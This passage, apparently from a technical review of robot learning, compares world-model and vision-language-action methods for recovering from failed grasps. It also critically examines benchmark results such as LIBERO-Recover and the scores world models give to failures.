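2. Yu and colleagues train a world model on both kinds of recording. It starts from Cosmos-Predict2.5, an NVIDIA model pretrained on internet video. Given recent frames and a planned series of movements, it generates the frames that the gripper's camera would record.
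3. Software picks a random moment in a demonstration and plans a short path away from it and straight back. It accepts only directions at least 120 degrees away from the demonstrator's next movement, so the way back points roughly where the demonstrator was heading.
4. The world model generates the images along this path. The outward half goes in the bin, and the return half becomes an example of getting back on course.
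5. At the end of the path the camera is back where it started, so the last generated image should match the real one. A separate image model scores the match, and software discards every path with a below-average score.
6. The policy, NVIDIA's VLA GR00T N1.5, trains on the demonstrations together with 1,500 generated returns per task.

In the main test, the robot had to push a soft bag across a table into a basket, with three runs from each of ten starting positions. With five demonstrations, WM-DAgger succeeded in 93.3% of runs (28 of 30), compared with 26.7% (eight of 30) for plain imitation. An earlier method that generates single images instead of video reached 40%. Plain imitation improved to only 30% with 20 ordinary demonstrations.

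In a pick-and-place task with 30 runs per object, WM-DAgger succeeded 80% to 90% of the time on three familiar objects, while plain imitation succeeded at most 13.3% of the time. On two new objects, WM-DAgger succeeded 63.3% and 76.7% of the time, compared with 0% and 10% for plain imitation. Towel folding was harder, and WM-DAgger succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 0% for plain imitation.

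When Yu and colleagues removed the rule about directions in step 3, success at pushing the bag with 20 demonstrations fell from 96.7% to zero, and the robot moved erratically. The world model was the same, but the examples now taught the policy to move in directions unrelated to the task. Predicting well how the scene changes was not enough, because someone also had to decide which movements count as corrections. Removing the image check in step 5 also lowered success, although they report the resulting rate as 66.7% in one place and 46.7% in another.

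This trains the robot for a fairly mild kind of failure. The generated paths move the gripper off course and back, and none shows an empty gripper opening for another try. The image check would probably even discard harder cases, such as the arm knocking the bag aside on its way, because the final image would no longer match the original. Yu and colleagues have good evidence that their robot learned to correct its course before it missed, but they didn't test what it does after a miss.

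### WMPO lets the policy fail inside the model

WMPO, the method of Zhu and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning instead of specifying the correction in advance. The attempts take place in generated video, so a failed attempt breaks nothing and nobody has to put the objects back.

Zhu and colleagues train a VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, on demonstrations and a video world model on Open X-Embodiment. They then run the VLA on the actual task, 128 times in the smaller version of the experiment, and train the world model further on recordings of those runs. This step matters because the public recordings in Open X-Embodiment contain so few failures. Without it, according to Zhu and colleagues, the failures the model generates remain "brittle and unfaithful".

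Practice then starts from a real image of the scene. The policy outputs a chunk of eight movements, the world model generates the next eight frames, and the policy uses those frames to choose its next chunk. This continues until there is a video of a complete attempt. A separate model, trained on real recordings, judges whether the attempt succeeded. The policy makes a whole group of attempts from the same starting image, something that is hard to arrange with physical objects, and each attempt i gets a score:

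Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here Rᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training raises the probability of the movements in attempts with a positive score and lowers it for the others. A success therefore counts for more in a group that mostly failed. If all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare, so the software draws new ones.

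Zhu and colleagues tested this on four precise handling tasks in simulation, from 128 starting states each. The original policy completed 33.6% of runs on average. After practice in the world model, it completed 47.1%. The better of two methods that learned from the same 128 runs without a world model completed 37.3%. With 1,280 runs, these figures rose to 57.6% and 42.4%.

One of the tasks is to fit a square piece over a stick. When the original policy bumped the piece against the stick, it kept pushing until time ran out. The policy trained with WMPO lifted the piece, lined it up again and completed the task. Zhu and colleagues say that the demonstrations contained no such correction. They give an example of the behaviour but don't count how often it occurred. It probably arose because some of the imagined attempts included a bump followed by a lift, some of those succeeded, and training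 then made the lift more likely.

The evidence from a physical robot is weaker. With 5 mm of clearance between the piece and the stick, the original policy succeeded in 53% of 30 runs, the better-performing alternative in 60%, and WMPO in 70%. The gap between the last two is three runs, which could easily be due to chance.

### RECAP, RISE and corrections chosen by prediction

Physical Intelligence's method for learning from experience, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own successes and failures, and recordings in which a person took over to correct the robot. A learned value model estimates how close each state is to success, and the policy trains on all the data with a label for whether each movement improved the situation. At run time the policy receives the "improved" label as an input, so it favours movements associated with progress. A lift with an empty gripper, for example,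 stays in the training data but is labelled as not improving the situation.

*RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) begins with much the same recipe and then adds practice in a world model. WMPO generates whole attempts, but RISE generates at most two consecutive chunks from any recorded state, because errors in generated video build up over time. A value model scores the predicted frames, so RISE can evaluate a movement without generating the rest of the task. Yang and colleagues compared RISE with several other ways of training π0.5 on a two-armed robot.

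| Task | Demonstrations only | With human corrections (DAgger) | RECAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bricks from a moving conveyor | 35% | 15% | 50% | 85% |
| Packing clothes into a backpack | 30% | 50% | 40% | 85% |
| Closing a box | 35% | 40% | 60% | 95% |

All these success rates are multiples of five, which would fit 20 runs per task. The RECAP column comes from Yang and colleagues' own reconstruction of the method, because Physical Intelligence built the original on π0.6, a newer model that Yang's team could not use. In the DAgger column, human corrections made the brick sorting worse, which suggests that experience of failure is not always enough.

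In a separate test on the brick task, Yang and colleagues measured what the generated scenes contributed. The robot completed the task 35% of the time when trained on recorded data alone. This rose to 40% when the policy could propose new movements from the recorded scenes, and to 70% when it could continue from scenes that the world model had generated. Recorded data, which included failed runs and human corrections, remained essential. When it made up only a tenth of the training mix, the robot completed the task 5% of the time.

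Dynamics-Guided Action Correction, the method of Chen and colleagues, makes more use of human video. They pretrain three models on it: a policy, a world model that predicts the result of a movement, and a value model. They describe each movement only by wrist pose and how far the hand has closed, so that human and robot data share a format. They then adapt the world model and the value model to the robot using recorded successes and failures from its attempts at simple actions, such as closing a drawer.

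For a recorded moment in a failed run, such as a gripper closing beside a cup, the software searches for a moment in a successful run that looks similar and comes at a similar point in the task. It uses the successful run to steer the policy in generating several alternative movements for the current scene, rather than copying the successful movement, because the cup may be somewhere else. The world model predicts where each alternative would lead, the value model picks the most promising one, and that movement becomes a training example for the next version of the policy.

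Across seven tasks on two physical robots, average success rose from 40% with plain imitation to 81%. These averages are consistent with 15 runs per task, which would mean 42 and 85 successes out of 105. On five of the tasks, using the same models and recordings, the method reached 85.3%, compared with 70.7% for a RISE-style pipeline. *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier edition of the work, reports 76.0% for RISE, so the size of that lead is uncertain. In the same edition, RECAP without its human corrections raised success from π0.5's 62.7% to 68.0%, while Dynamics-Guided Action Correction raised it to 88.0% from the same starting point.

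Chen and colleagues also ran the generated corrections directly on the robot and report that they enabled recovery from failed runs. This is more direct evidence of recovery than a higher task success rate, because a policy can also succeed more often by making fewer mistakes. But the method generates no correction when it finds no successful run that is similar enough. If a cup has tipped over and no successful run contained a tipped cup, the robot may well learn nothing from the failure.

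### What practice in a world model concedes

Results from these methods give considerable support to the view that recovery can come from learned physics. Several policies that practised in a world model's predictions improved by wide margins when run on a physical robot, which would not have happened if the predictions were useless. Some of the useful knowledge evidently comes from video. When Yu and colleagues left out the play data, WM-DAgger still succeeded in 83.3% of bag-pushing runs, with a world model trained only on internet video and 20 successful demonstrations. WMPO's robot also found a correction that nobody had demonstrated.

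Those who think recovery has to be trained point out that in every case the developers added a training stage in which the policy met off-course or failed states and learned what to do there. In WMPO, RISE and Dynamics-Guided Action Correction, the world model also had to learn from the robot's failures before the policy could usefully practice in it. This is a problem for a WAM that relies on pretraining alone. If video and successful recordings don't teach the model to predict a failed grasp accurately, a policy that acts on its predictions is less reliable right after a grasp fails.

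The two views differ over when the world model should help. WM-DAgger, WMPO and RISE use it to train a VLA. After training, the robot runs the VLA alone, so any knowledge of physics helps only through what the VLA learned during practice. Supporters of WAMs expect that knowledge to help at the moment of failure, including in situations that no practice covered. None of these experiments tested that, because none compared how well the same WAM recovered from a failure before and after it had practised failures.

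## How often robots recover from failures in tests

Liu and colleagues tested four VLAs and two WAMs on the 2,178 simulated scenarios of LIBERO-Recover, and all six did badly. The best completed about half of the simple retries and about one in 20 of the recoveries that required clearing an obstruction. The WAMs completed far fewer simple retries than the VLAs, but flaws in the comparison limit what it shows about learned physics.

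### How LIBERO-Recover collects its failures

LIBERO is an older benchmark of 130 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and the best policies now complete nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues ran policies on these tasks without disturbing any objects and recorded the failures that occurred. Qwen3.5-27B, a model that can analyse video, marked the moment of failure in each recording and proposed one of the four recovery levels. Four experienced robot operators then checked its labels.

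In each test, software restores the simulator to a recorded failure state and moves each loose object by up to 2 cm, to see whether the policy can cope with small variations. The policy then takes control and has 520 commands, or 26 seconds, to complete the original task. It attempts each scenario ten times, five starting with the gripper open and five with it fully closed.

The software opens the gripper before half of the attempts, a step the BEHAVIOR Challenge winner rarely took by itself. The success rates by level combine these attempts with the other half, so they don't measure how often a policy opened an empty gripper by itself.

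The choice of failures, however, makes the test harder than everyday operation. If a policy fumbles a grasp and corrects it a moment later, the fumble doesn't count as a failure state, so it isn't used as a scenario. LIBERO-Recover therefore measures how often policies recover from situations where some policy had already failed to recover, and their recovery rate over all slips is probably higher. Several of the tested policies also supplied failures, and any policy that supplied an unusually large share would be at a disadvantage.

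### Success at each level

LIBERO divides its tasks into four groups. The table averages the rates that Liu and colleagues report for each group, giving the groups equal weight.

| Policy | Type | L1, retry | L2, adapt the action | L3, restore the object | L4, clear the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | VLA | 48% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| π0 | VLA | 47% | 24% | 14% | 4% |
| π0-FAST | VLA | 40% | 23% | 16% | 4% |
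| GR00T N1.5 | VLA | 30% | 26% | 15% | 1% |
| Wan2-Policy | WAM | 18% | 16% | 13% | 4% |
| Cosmos-Predict2-Policy | WAM | 15% | 15% | 10% | 0% |

Ordinary success rates are a poor predictor of these results. OpenVLA-OFT completes 97.1% of LIBERO tasks from their normal starting positions, but every policy scored 0.0% at L4 in the largest group, which contains 100 of the 130 tasks.

Average recovery rates fall as the levels get harder, but rates in individual groups don't always. In the group about a bowl's position, for example, Wan2-Policy completed 3.6% of the L2 recoveries and 12.4% of the L4 recoveries. L4 failures are the rarest, so chance affects their rates more.

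Even at L1, policies did not recover reliably despite frequent feedback. A policy that acts in chunks of eight commands executes 65 chunks in 26 seconds. If the chunks were independent, OpenVLA-OFT's 48% recovery rate would mean that each chunk had only about a 1% chance of producing a recovery. The chunks probably aren't independent, because a policy that fails to recover early tends to repeat the same mistake.

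Failed attempts can also make later success less likely. Liu and colleagues compared performance before and after each failure. Average success fell from 38.3% to 5.0% in the group with ten different objects to put in a basket, and from 26.2% to 0.3% in the group of 100 tasks. In one example, they saved the state of a failing GR00T run every 20 commands and restarted the policy from each saved state. It completed the task from the two states before the failure and from none of the later ones. They suggest that repeated attempts push the scene further from anything in the training data.

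### What the two WAMs can tell us

At L1, the VLAs averaged 30% to 48% and the WAMs 15% to 18%. If video pretraining teaches a policy to retry after a miss, the effect should be easiest to see at this level. Taken at face value, the result is evidence against the hope that video pretraining gives WAMs this ability.

However, the two WAMs may have had less information than the four VLAs. Liu and colleagues list the robot's joint readings as an input for only the VLAs in one place, but say elsewhere that every policy received them. Without these readings, the WAMs would have lacked one of the clearest signs of a missed grasp, a fully closed gripper.

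The WAMs also work differently from DreamZero. Wan2-Policy and Cosmos-Predict2-Policy each pass internal features from a video model to an added network, called an action head, that outputs movements. Neither has to generate a video of a second attempt and then follow it. Their poor results are evidence against this way of using a video model, but only weak evidence against DreamZero's.

Liu and colleagues rebuilt all six policies in one software framework, mostly on image-and-language models from the Qwen family, and trained them on LIBERO demonstrations. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that none of the six is quite the policy it is named after. The π0 that Physical Intelligence released, for example, had learned from a great deal of other robot data.

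There also seem to be errors in the published results. Each policy has 16 success rates, one for each level in each group, and π0 and OpenVLA-OFT match to the decimal place on seven of them. Two policies are very unlikely to match so often over so many attempts, so some of the numbers may have been copied by mistake. The text also gives OpenVLA-OFT's overall recovery rate as 20.8%, but the four rates in the accompanying table average 23.0%. The gap at L1 doesn't depend on these two policies, since π0-FAST and GR00T also did much better than the WAMs.

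### The claim that WAMs recover more consistently

Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that WAMs recover more stably than VLAs. They rely on a measure called recovery consistency. If R is the recovery rate on each task, written as a number between 0 and 1, then:

consistency = 1 − standard deviation of R across tasks

Cosmos-Predict2-Policy scored 0.88 and Wan2-Policy 0.87, both higher than the VLAs. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict how actions change a scene adapts better to unexpected states.

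But a policy can also get a high score by failing in almost every attempt. Suppose one policy recovers in 0%, 5% and 10% of attempts on three tasks, and another in 20%, 50% and 80%. The first scores 0.96 and the second 0.76, even though the second recovers more often on its worst task than the first does on its best. A policy that never recovered would score a perfect 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their appendix and advise reading the measure together with the success rate.

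The success rates leave little support for the claim that WAMs are steadier than VLAs. Cosmos-Predict2-Policy averages about 10% over its 16 results, and its consistency score implies a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, which is larger than that average. Showing that WAMs are steadier would require comparing a WAM and a VLA that recover about equally often.

### Shorter chunks, memory and recovery training

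Liu and colleagues looked for ways to raise the recovery rate and got their clearest result from changing chunk length, the number of commands a robot carries out between updates. When they increased it from four to 32, robots recovered less often in all four groups of tasks, with the largest drops generally at the longest settings. At 20 commands a second, a robot acts without responding to the cameras for 0.2 seconds with a chunk of four commands and for 1.6 seconds with a chunk of 32.

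It is not entirely clear how this test was run. The paper says that every policy predicts eight commands at a time and that only the number executed varied, but a policy can't execute 32 commands if it has predicted only eight. The direction of the result is still what one would expect if feedback matters.

They also report that policies recover more often when they can see the first image of the task, which could serve as a reference for what has changed. GR00T's average recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 18.9%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 20.8% to 26.8%. According to their appendix, however, the policies received the eight images before the current one instead of the first image of the task. If these versions also followed the same training recipe as the versions trained on recovery examples, as the appendix states, they should be compared with those versions, which scored 21.2% and 25.4%. The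 earlier images would then have lowered GR00T's recovery rate by 2.3 points and raised OpenVLA-OFT's by 1.4, which is no clear benefit.

Four people recorded the recovery examples by steering the simulated arm out of 413 failure states, none of which appeared in the final test. Their 3,184 recordings supplied about 40% of the images in a new training mix. After training on this mix, GR00T's recovery rate rose by 3.4 percentage points. OpenVLA-OFT's rose by either 4.6 or 2.4 points, because the paper's text and table give different starting figures.

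This gain is small for so much recovery data, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the view that recovery has to be trained. After this training, a policy still reached for a fallen juice container and a fallen moka pot as if they were standing. WMPO and RISE achieved larger gains in task success by letting the policy practise and learn from the outcomes, while these policies only imitated people. Training also went through only about half of the data, and only once, so more training might have helped.

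The recovery examples barely changed success rates on ordinary LIBERO tasks. GR00T's rate went from 86.5% to 87.2%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 97.1% to 96.6%. Liu and colleagues conclude that policies trained to recover from recorded failure states don't transfer this ability to failures in their own runs.

Their numbers are too small to show that. Let F be the share of ordinary runs that enter a failure state, and r the recovery rate. The share of runs that end in failure is then:

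final failures = F × (1 − r)

GR00T originally failed in 13.5% of runs and had r = 0.178, which gives F = 0.164. If r rises to 0.212 and the ability transfers completely, final failures fall to 12.9% and success rises to 87.1%, close to the measured 87.2%. For OpenVLA-OFT, complete transfer would raise success by less than 0.2 percentage points. This calculation assumes that every failed run passes through states like those in the benchmark. Even so, it shows that recovery training could have transferred completely and still barely changed success in ordinary runs, because GR00T seldom failed and OpenVLA-OFT hardly ever did.

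### Recoveries counted on a physical robot

LIBERO-Recover runs entirely in simulation, so it leaves out worn joints, noisy cameras and real friction. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) counted recoveries on the SO-101, a cheap tabletop arm whose imprecise movements cause many failures. They tested three VLAs (π0.5, Wall-X and SmolVLA) and ACT, an imitation policy without image-and-language pretraining. They tested no WAMs.

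Each policy was trained on 100 demonstrations per task and then tested 20 times on each of four tasks: moving a pen, sorting coloured blocks, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. The last column below gives the 95% Wilson interval, which is roughly the range of true recovery rates compatible with so few observations.

| Policy | Tasks completed, of 80 attempts | Recoveries counted | Recovery rate | 95% interval |
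|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 45 | 8 of 26 opportunities | 30.8% | 17–50% |
| Wall-X | 41 | 8 of 39 | 20.5% | 11–36% |
| ACT | 27 | 2 of 31 | 6.5% | 2–21% |
| SmolVLA | 26 | 1 of 31 | 3.2% | 1–16% |

π0.5 and Wall-X probably do recover more often than the other two. The order within each pair could easily be chance. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they treat the opportunities as independent, and several could come from the same run.

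Yu and Qiu define recovery more loosely than in LIBERO-Recover. They count a recovery when the robot restores a workable state and resumes the task, even if it later fails. A robot that picks up a cup on its second attempt but drops it before reaching the shelf could still count as having recovered.

The number of opportunities is also puzzlingly low. Yu and Qiu define opportunities as all the failure events during the tests. π0.5 failed in 35 of its 80 attempts and recovered from eight other failures, which suggests at least 43 events. Eight recoveries out of 43 would be 19%, and the same calculation gives 17% for Wall-X. Perhaps Yu and Qiu left out failures that nobody could have repaired, but then the rates depend on a judgement that other researchers would find hard to reproduce.

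Recovery rates varied greatly by task. The four policies together recovered in 11 of 62 opportunities while packing snacks, but in only 1 of 39 while sorting blocks. Six of π0.5's eight recoveries came in packing, where it had 12 opportunities. A policy's overall recovery rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks the experimenters chose.

Yu and Qiu also recorded what they call state mismatch, in which a policy continues as if an earlier step had worked, for example by making the carrying motion with an empty gripper, as the cup robot did. State mismatch occurred in 52 of ACT's 53 failed attempts and 16 of π0.5's 35. Pretraining seems to help a policy respond to an empty gripper, but π0.5 was pretrained on robot data as well as images and text, and either could be responsible. Yu and Qiu don't report checking the demonstrations or the pretraining data for corrections, so these recoveries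 don't show that a policy can recover from failures absent from its training.

### Does predicting the future help in other ways?

WAMs have done better on another kind of test, in which researchers change the scene before the robot starts. LIBERO-Plus takes the LIBERO tasks and alters the camera position, background, lighting, image noise, instruction wording, object layout or the robot's starting pose. It has 10,030 test runs in all. The policies below were trained only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations.

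The cleanest evidence comes from Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*. They started with a single VLA and added future prediction in four different ways, keeping the rest of the setup the same. Each version learns to output actions and also to predict how a fixed image encoder will describe the coming frames. The training loss is:

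total loss = action loss + λ × (1 − cosine similarity of predicted and actual future features)

Here λ sets how much weight the prediction gets, and the cosine similarity is 1 when the two descriptions point in the same direction. One design uses the prediction only to shape the VLA's internal features during training. The other three give the action network access to features from the prediction through extra inputs, a parallel network or a separate predictor.

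| Change to the scene | Success without future prediction | Success with it, across the four designs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 48.2% | 54.4–59.7% |
| Image noise | 65.3% | 69.5–74.2% |
| Background | 92.9% | 93.5–96.3% |
| Object layout | 71.3% | 69.5–75.9% |
| Lighting | 96.0% | 94.6–97.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 91.4% | 88.5–91.6% |
| Robot's starting pose | 51.4% | 46.8–53.5% |
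| All changes | 71.8% | 72.9–76.2% |

Future prediction helped most when the camera had moved, and it also helped with noise and new backgrounds in all four designs. Ma, Chen and colleagues report a smaller gain from adding the same parallel network without the prediction objective, so the larger model doesn't explain all of the benefit.

This benefit is different from recovery. When the camera has moved, the policy only has to reach for, grasp and lift the cup as usual, even though the picture looks different. After a missed grasp, it has to do something else, even though the picture may look almost normal. Learning to ignore changes in appearance helps when the camera has moved, but it could hurt recovery if the policy also ignores the small difference between a full gripper and an empty one.

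In *ResWAM*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that on LIBERO, an image encoder's descriptions of the current frame and the frame at the end of the action chunk have an average cosine similarity of 0.96. A model trained to predict the whole future scene can therefore do well mostly by copying the background, and may miss small differences. Fan and colleagues instead trained their model to predict only what changes, which raised success on a set of simulated two-handed tasks from 90.9% to 93.8%.

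Of the seven changes in LIBERO-Plus, a different starting pose is the closest to a failure state, since it puts the arm somewhere the demonstrations didn't begin. With this change, three of the four designs did worse than the VLA without future prediction. These runs don't start from a failure, so they don't test recovery either, but they give no sign that the gains would carry over to it.

In other tests by Ma, Chen and colleagues, future prediction raised success on long two-handed tasks in simulation from 30.7% to between 47.2% and 57.0%, a much larger gain than on short tasks. Robots have more chances to make mistakes in a long task, so the larger gain may come partly from better recovery, but it may also come from making fewer mistakes. When the researchers also randomised the scenes, the gain on long tasks shrank to between 1.3 and 3.7 percentage points. On tasks with moving objects,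 where a policy has to keep adjusting, success rose from 10.6% to at most 15.5%.

Adding future prediction to the pretrained π0.5 changed its average success on the two-handed tasks by −5.5 to +2.6 points, depending on the design. None of the four designs starts from a pretrained video generator, so the study tests future prediction as a training objective. It does not test whether learning from web video helps robots try again after a failure.

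### Comparing whole WAMs with whole VLAs

Published comparisons of complete systems on LIBERO-Plus are harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues list eight VLAs with average success between 15.6% and 79.5%, and six WAMs between 44.0% and 81.1%. Their own ResWAM scored highest, but it builds on an image-and-language model and has no pretrained video model, so by the definition used here it is a VLA with an added prediction objective.

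Papers also report different scores for the same baseline. Fan and colleagues give π0.5 an average of 65.8%, while Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Faster-WAM*, give it 85.7%, although both report 51.5% for another baseline, the WAM Fast-WAM. π0.5 would beat every WAM in either comparison with the higher score but lose to several with the lower one.

How a WAM uses its video model can matter more than whether it has one. Faster-WAM and Fast-WAM both build on the five-billion-parameter video generator Wan2.2 and perform almost equally well on ordinary LIBERO. On LIBERO-Plus, Faster-WAM scores 78.3% and Fast-WAM 51.5%. With a changed camera position, they score 76.5% and 16.4%. The main difference between the two systems is that Faster-WAM uses a much smaller network to turn the video model's features into movements, and this network receives the instruction and the robot's state only through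 the video model.

LIBERO-Recover's Wan2-Policy builds on the same video generator. If the way the generator connects to the action network can change robustness by this much, it could also change recovery, and a better-designed WAM might recover far more often than Wan2-Policy did. The LIBERO-Plus scores don't show whether it would, because Faster-WAM was not tested on LIBERO-Recover.

Both teams also tested WAMs on physical arms. Fan and colleagues gave each policy 90 attempts at putting an eraser in a drawer, putting a cucumber on a plate and stacking blocks. ResWAM succeeded 72 times, π0.5 63 times and LaWAM, which predicts future scene features, 62 times. Ma, Xue and colleagues gave most of their policies 80 attempts, and π0.5 succeeded 69 times, Faster-WAM 65 and Fast-WAM 64. Differences of this size could be due to chance, and π0.5 did worse than ResWAM in the first test but better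 than both WAMs in the second.

Speed was a more obvious problem for one WAM, LingBot-VA, which took almost 11 seconds to compute each action chunk on the workstation that Ma, Xue and colleagues used. Faster-WAM took 0.13 seconds. LingBot-VA picked up cubes and fruit reliably but succeeded in only 10% of attempts at pushing a T-shaped block into place. If it missed a cup, someone could easily move the cup before it finished planning another reach.

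Fan and colleagues say that on the physical arm, small slips by the VLAs "go uncorrected", so that a drawer stays ajar or a tower of blocks falls over. They credit ResWAM's success to its ability to anticipate such movements. But they count only completed tasks. To show that ResWAM corrects more of its slips than π0.5 does, they would have to count the slips and record how each one ended, as Yu and Qiu tried to do for the VLAs.

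## Whether the models predict a missed grasp correctly

A robot can anticipate a slip only if its model can predict one. A model trained mostly on successes may learn that objects rise when a gripper closes near them, whether or not the fingers made contact. After a miss, it would predict that the cup was in the gripper when it was still on the table. Recent tests have found this fault in several models, but how much it harms recovery depends on how the robot uses the prediction.

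### How successful recordings can teach the wrong rule

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, state the problem formally for a simplified model that predicts only success or failure. Let x be the situation, a the robot's action and f(x, a) the model's output. Suppose the recordings contain only one action for each situation, a = π(x). Then a second model that ignores the action,

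h(x) = f(x, π(x))

fits every recording exactly as well as f does. If each recording with the gripper beside the cup continues with a well-aimed grasp, a model can learn from the picture alone that the cup rises next. Nothing in the data tells it that a grasp 3 cm to the left would leave the cup behind.

Recordings in which different actions follow the same situation remove this shortcut. If one action succeeds and the other fails, a model that ignores the action must predict the same chance of success for both, and 50% gives the lowest logarithmic loss. That loss, summed over the pair, is 2 log 2, or about 1.39. A model that uses the action can bring it close to zero.

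The proof shows only that a model can fit recordings of successful grasps and still have this fault. A network may still learn about contact from related situations, and web video includes some missed grasps.

*MiraBench* (2026) calls this fault "optimism bias". In one of its examples, a real robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the video generator Wan2.2 shows a clean grasp and lift. The generated video has no visible flaw, so someone who saw only that would have no reason to doubt it. *MiraBench* attributes the error to the many successes in the training data.

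### Replaying real attempts in seven models

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, looked for such errors by giving each model the first image of a recorded real attempt and the commands that followed, then comparing the generated video with the recording. The 335 recordings show human hands and two kinds of robot picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water or opening drawers. In the recordings that people performed or steered, about 40% of the attempts fail. In one case, the gripper misses a piece of fruit, but a model shows a successful grasp.

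The outcome score comes from the AI model GPT-5.5, which describes the real image at the end of each attempt in statements such as "the banana is on the table" and then checks how many are also true of the generated image. The position score measures how closely the arm and the objects follow their real paths. The table gives both scores, out of 100, for the AgiBot G2 robot under human control.

| Model | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, whole recording (about two minutes) | Position, first 30 seconds |
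|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 |

The outcome score gives credit for each correct statement, so a score of 53 doesn't mean that a model predicted 53% of the attempts correctly. Suppose three pieces of fruit lie on the table and the gripper misses one. A model that wrongly shows this piece in the gripper still gets two of the three statements right, because the other two pieces haven't moved. The judging also misses some errors. When Duan and colleagues replaced the final image with an earlier one that contradicted the statement, the score fell by 68% on average instead of dropping to zero.

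Much of the difficulty is in predicting where the objects go. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 had a position score of 89.4 for the robot's arm and 45.4 for the objects. IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1, and every model scored higher for the arm than for the objects. This makes sense because the commands largely determine where the arm goes, but the model has to predict whether the fingers touched the fruit and what effect the contact had.

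The scoring method may explain part of the gap. The software divides each image into small patches and scores a match lower when few patches support it. Under the published formula, an object that covers only six patches can't score more than 43, even if the model predicts its position perfectly. An arm covers many more patches and avoids this penalty. The gap also covers all attempts, including successful ones, so it doesn't measure how often a model predicts a successful grasp when the robot actually missed. Duan and colleagues publish no separate score for failures.

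The result suggests that adding some failures to the training data is not enough. Duan and colleagues further trained all five models on 30 hours of AgiBot recordings in which about 20% of the attempts were failed or poor, and four of the five still had outcome scores in the fifties. The fifth, GE-Sim 2.0, did much better, perhaps because it receives the planned arm path as a drawing on the camera image, or because its earlier training used a very similar robot. Some of the researchers work for AgiBot, which made GE-Sim 2.0, or NVIDIA, which made Cosmos 3, so an independent repeat would be useful.

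### A WAM that scores failures like successes

Xu and colleagues examined four released models, three versions of Cosmos Policy and one of Ctrl-World. Cosmos Policy is a WAM that outputs actions, future images and a value, which should be higher when the task will succeed. They took successful demonstrations from LIBERO-Goal, one of the LIBERO task groups, changed the commands partway through and ran the changed commands in the simulator. This gave them 484 command sequences that they knew would fail. They had the model evaluate the original and the changed commands from the same starting image.

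Cosmos Policy gave 79% of the failing sequences a value above 0.5. Its average value was 0.601 for the failing sequences and 0.603 for their successful counterparts. Xu and colleagues also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. Cosmos Policy scored 0.497, about the same as the 0.5 expected from guessing. When used to control the robot, the same model completes 98.4% of these tasks.

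The test may be somewhat unfair to the model, which predicts only 16 commands ahead, because some failures may not be visible by then. The results behind the average also differ widely by type of failure. A version trained further on the official LIBERO data, which include some failed runs, had an AUROC of 0.88 when the arm reached past the object and 0.45 when the gripper didn't close firmly enough. Reaching past the object is probably the closest of the six types to the missed cup. The 0.88 is based on only 33 failures, but it suggests that the model can use the action in some cases.

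The evidence is less direct for the version trained on ALOHA, a two-armed robot. Freezing the arms, reversing the commands or opening both grippers changed the value by less than 0.01. Xu and colleagues never ran these commands, so they don't know which would have failed, but opening both grippers should make some difference when the robot is holding something.

In one test of Ctrl-World, a physical Franka arm had to pick up a cup and place it. After the model was adapted to the scene using successful recordings, its predictions were success-like for 65 of 71 real failures. "Success-like" means that, in a compressed numerical form, the predicted image was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. This measure probably exaggerates the problem, because on a separate set of 15 failures it classified 13 predictions as success-like, while three people who watched the videos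 judged only eight to be successes.

### Repairing the predictions with altered demonstrations

The repair method of Xu and colleagues, called CureWM, gives a model the kind of data that rules out ignoring the action.

1. Software takes a successful demonstration and changes its commands from a chosen moment on. It may make the arm overshoot, loosen the grip, release the object early or tilt the wrist, each at several strengths.
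2. The robot or simulator carries out the changed commands, and the software records whether the task failed. This step is necessary because many changed sequences still succeed.
3. The model trains on the failures, the altered runs that succeeded and ordinary data, with its design and training objective unchanged.

For LIBERO, this produced 242 failures and 580 successes. The table compares CureWM with the same model after equally long training on ordinary data.

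| Test | Measure | Ordinary data | CureWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | Failures given a value above 0.5 | 80% | 30% |
| LIBERO-Goal | Successes given a value of 0.5 or less | 31% | 38% |
| LIBERO-Goal | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | AUROC | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| LIBERO-Object | AUROC | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| LIBERO-10 | AUROC | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Franka arm with a cup | Failures with success-like predictions | 27 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

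The 30% comes from the best of four training runs, and the average across the four was 38%. The repair helped on two other groups of LIBERO tasks for which the model had no altered demonstrations, but had almost no effect on the long tasks of LIBERO-10. Repairing the model on the cup task didn't improve its predictions for picking up a cube. On 15 real cup failures, the human judges accepted eight of the model's videos as successes before the repair and none after it.

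Xu and colleagues found that the source of the failures made a difference. They trained one model on 140 altered demonstrations that had failed and another, for the same amount, on 140 failures from the policy's own runs. The average gap in value between successes and failures was 0.124 for the first model and 0.014 for the second. They warn that the two sets also contained different kinds of failure at different times, so the shared starting point may not explain the whole difference. If it explains much of the difference, developers could collect many failures and still leave most of the bias in place.

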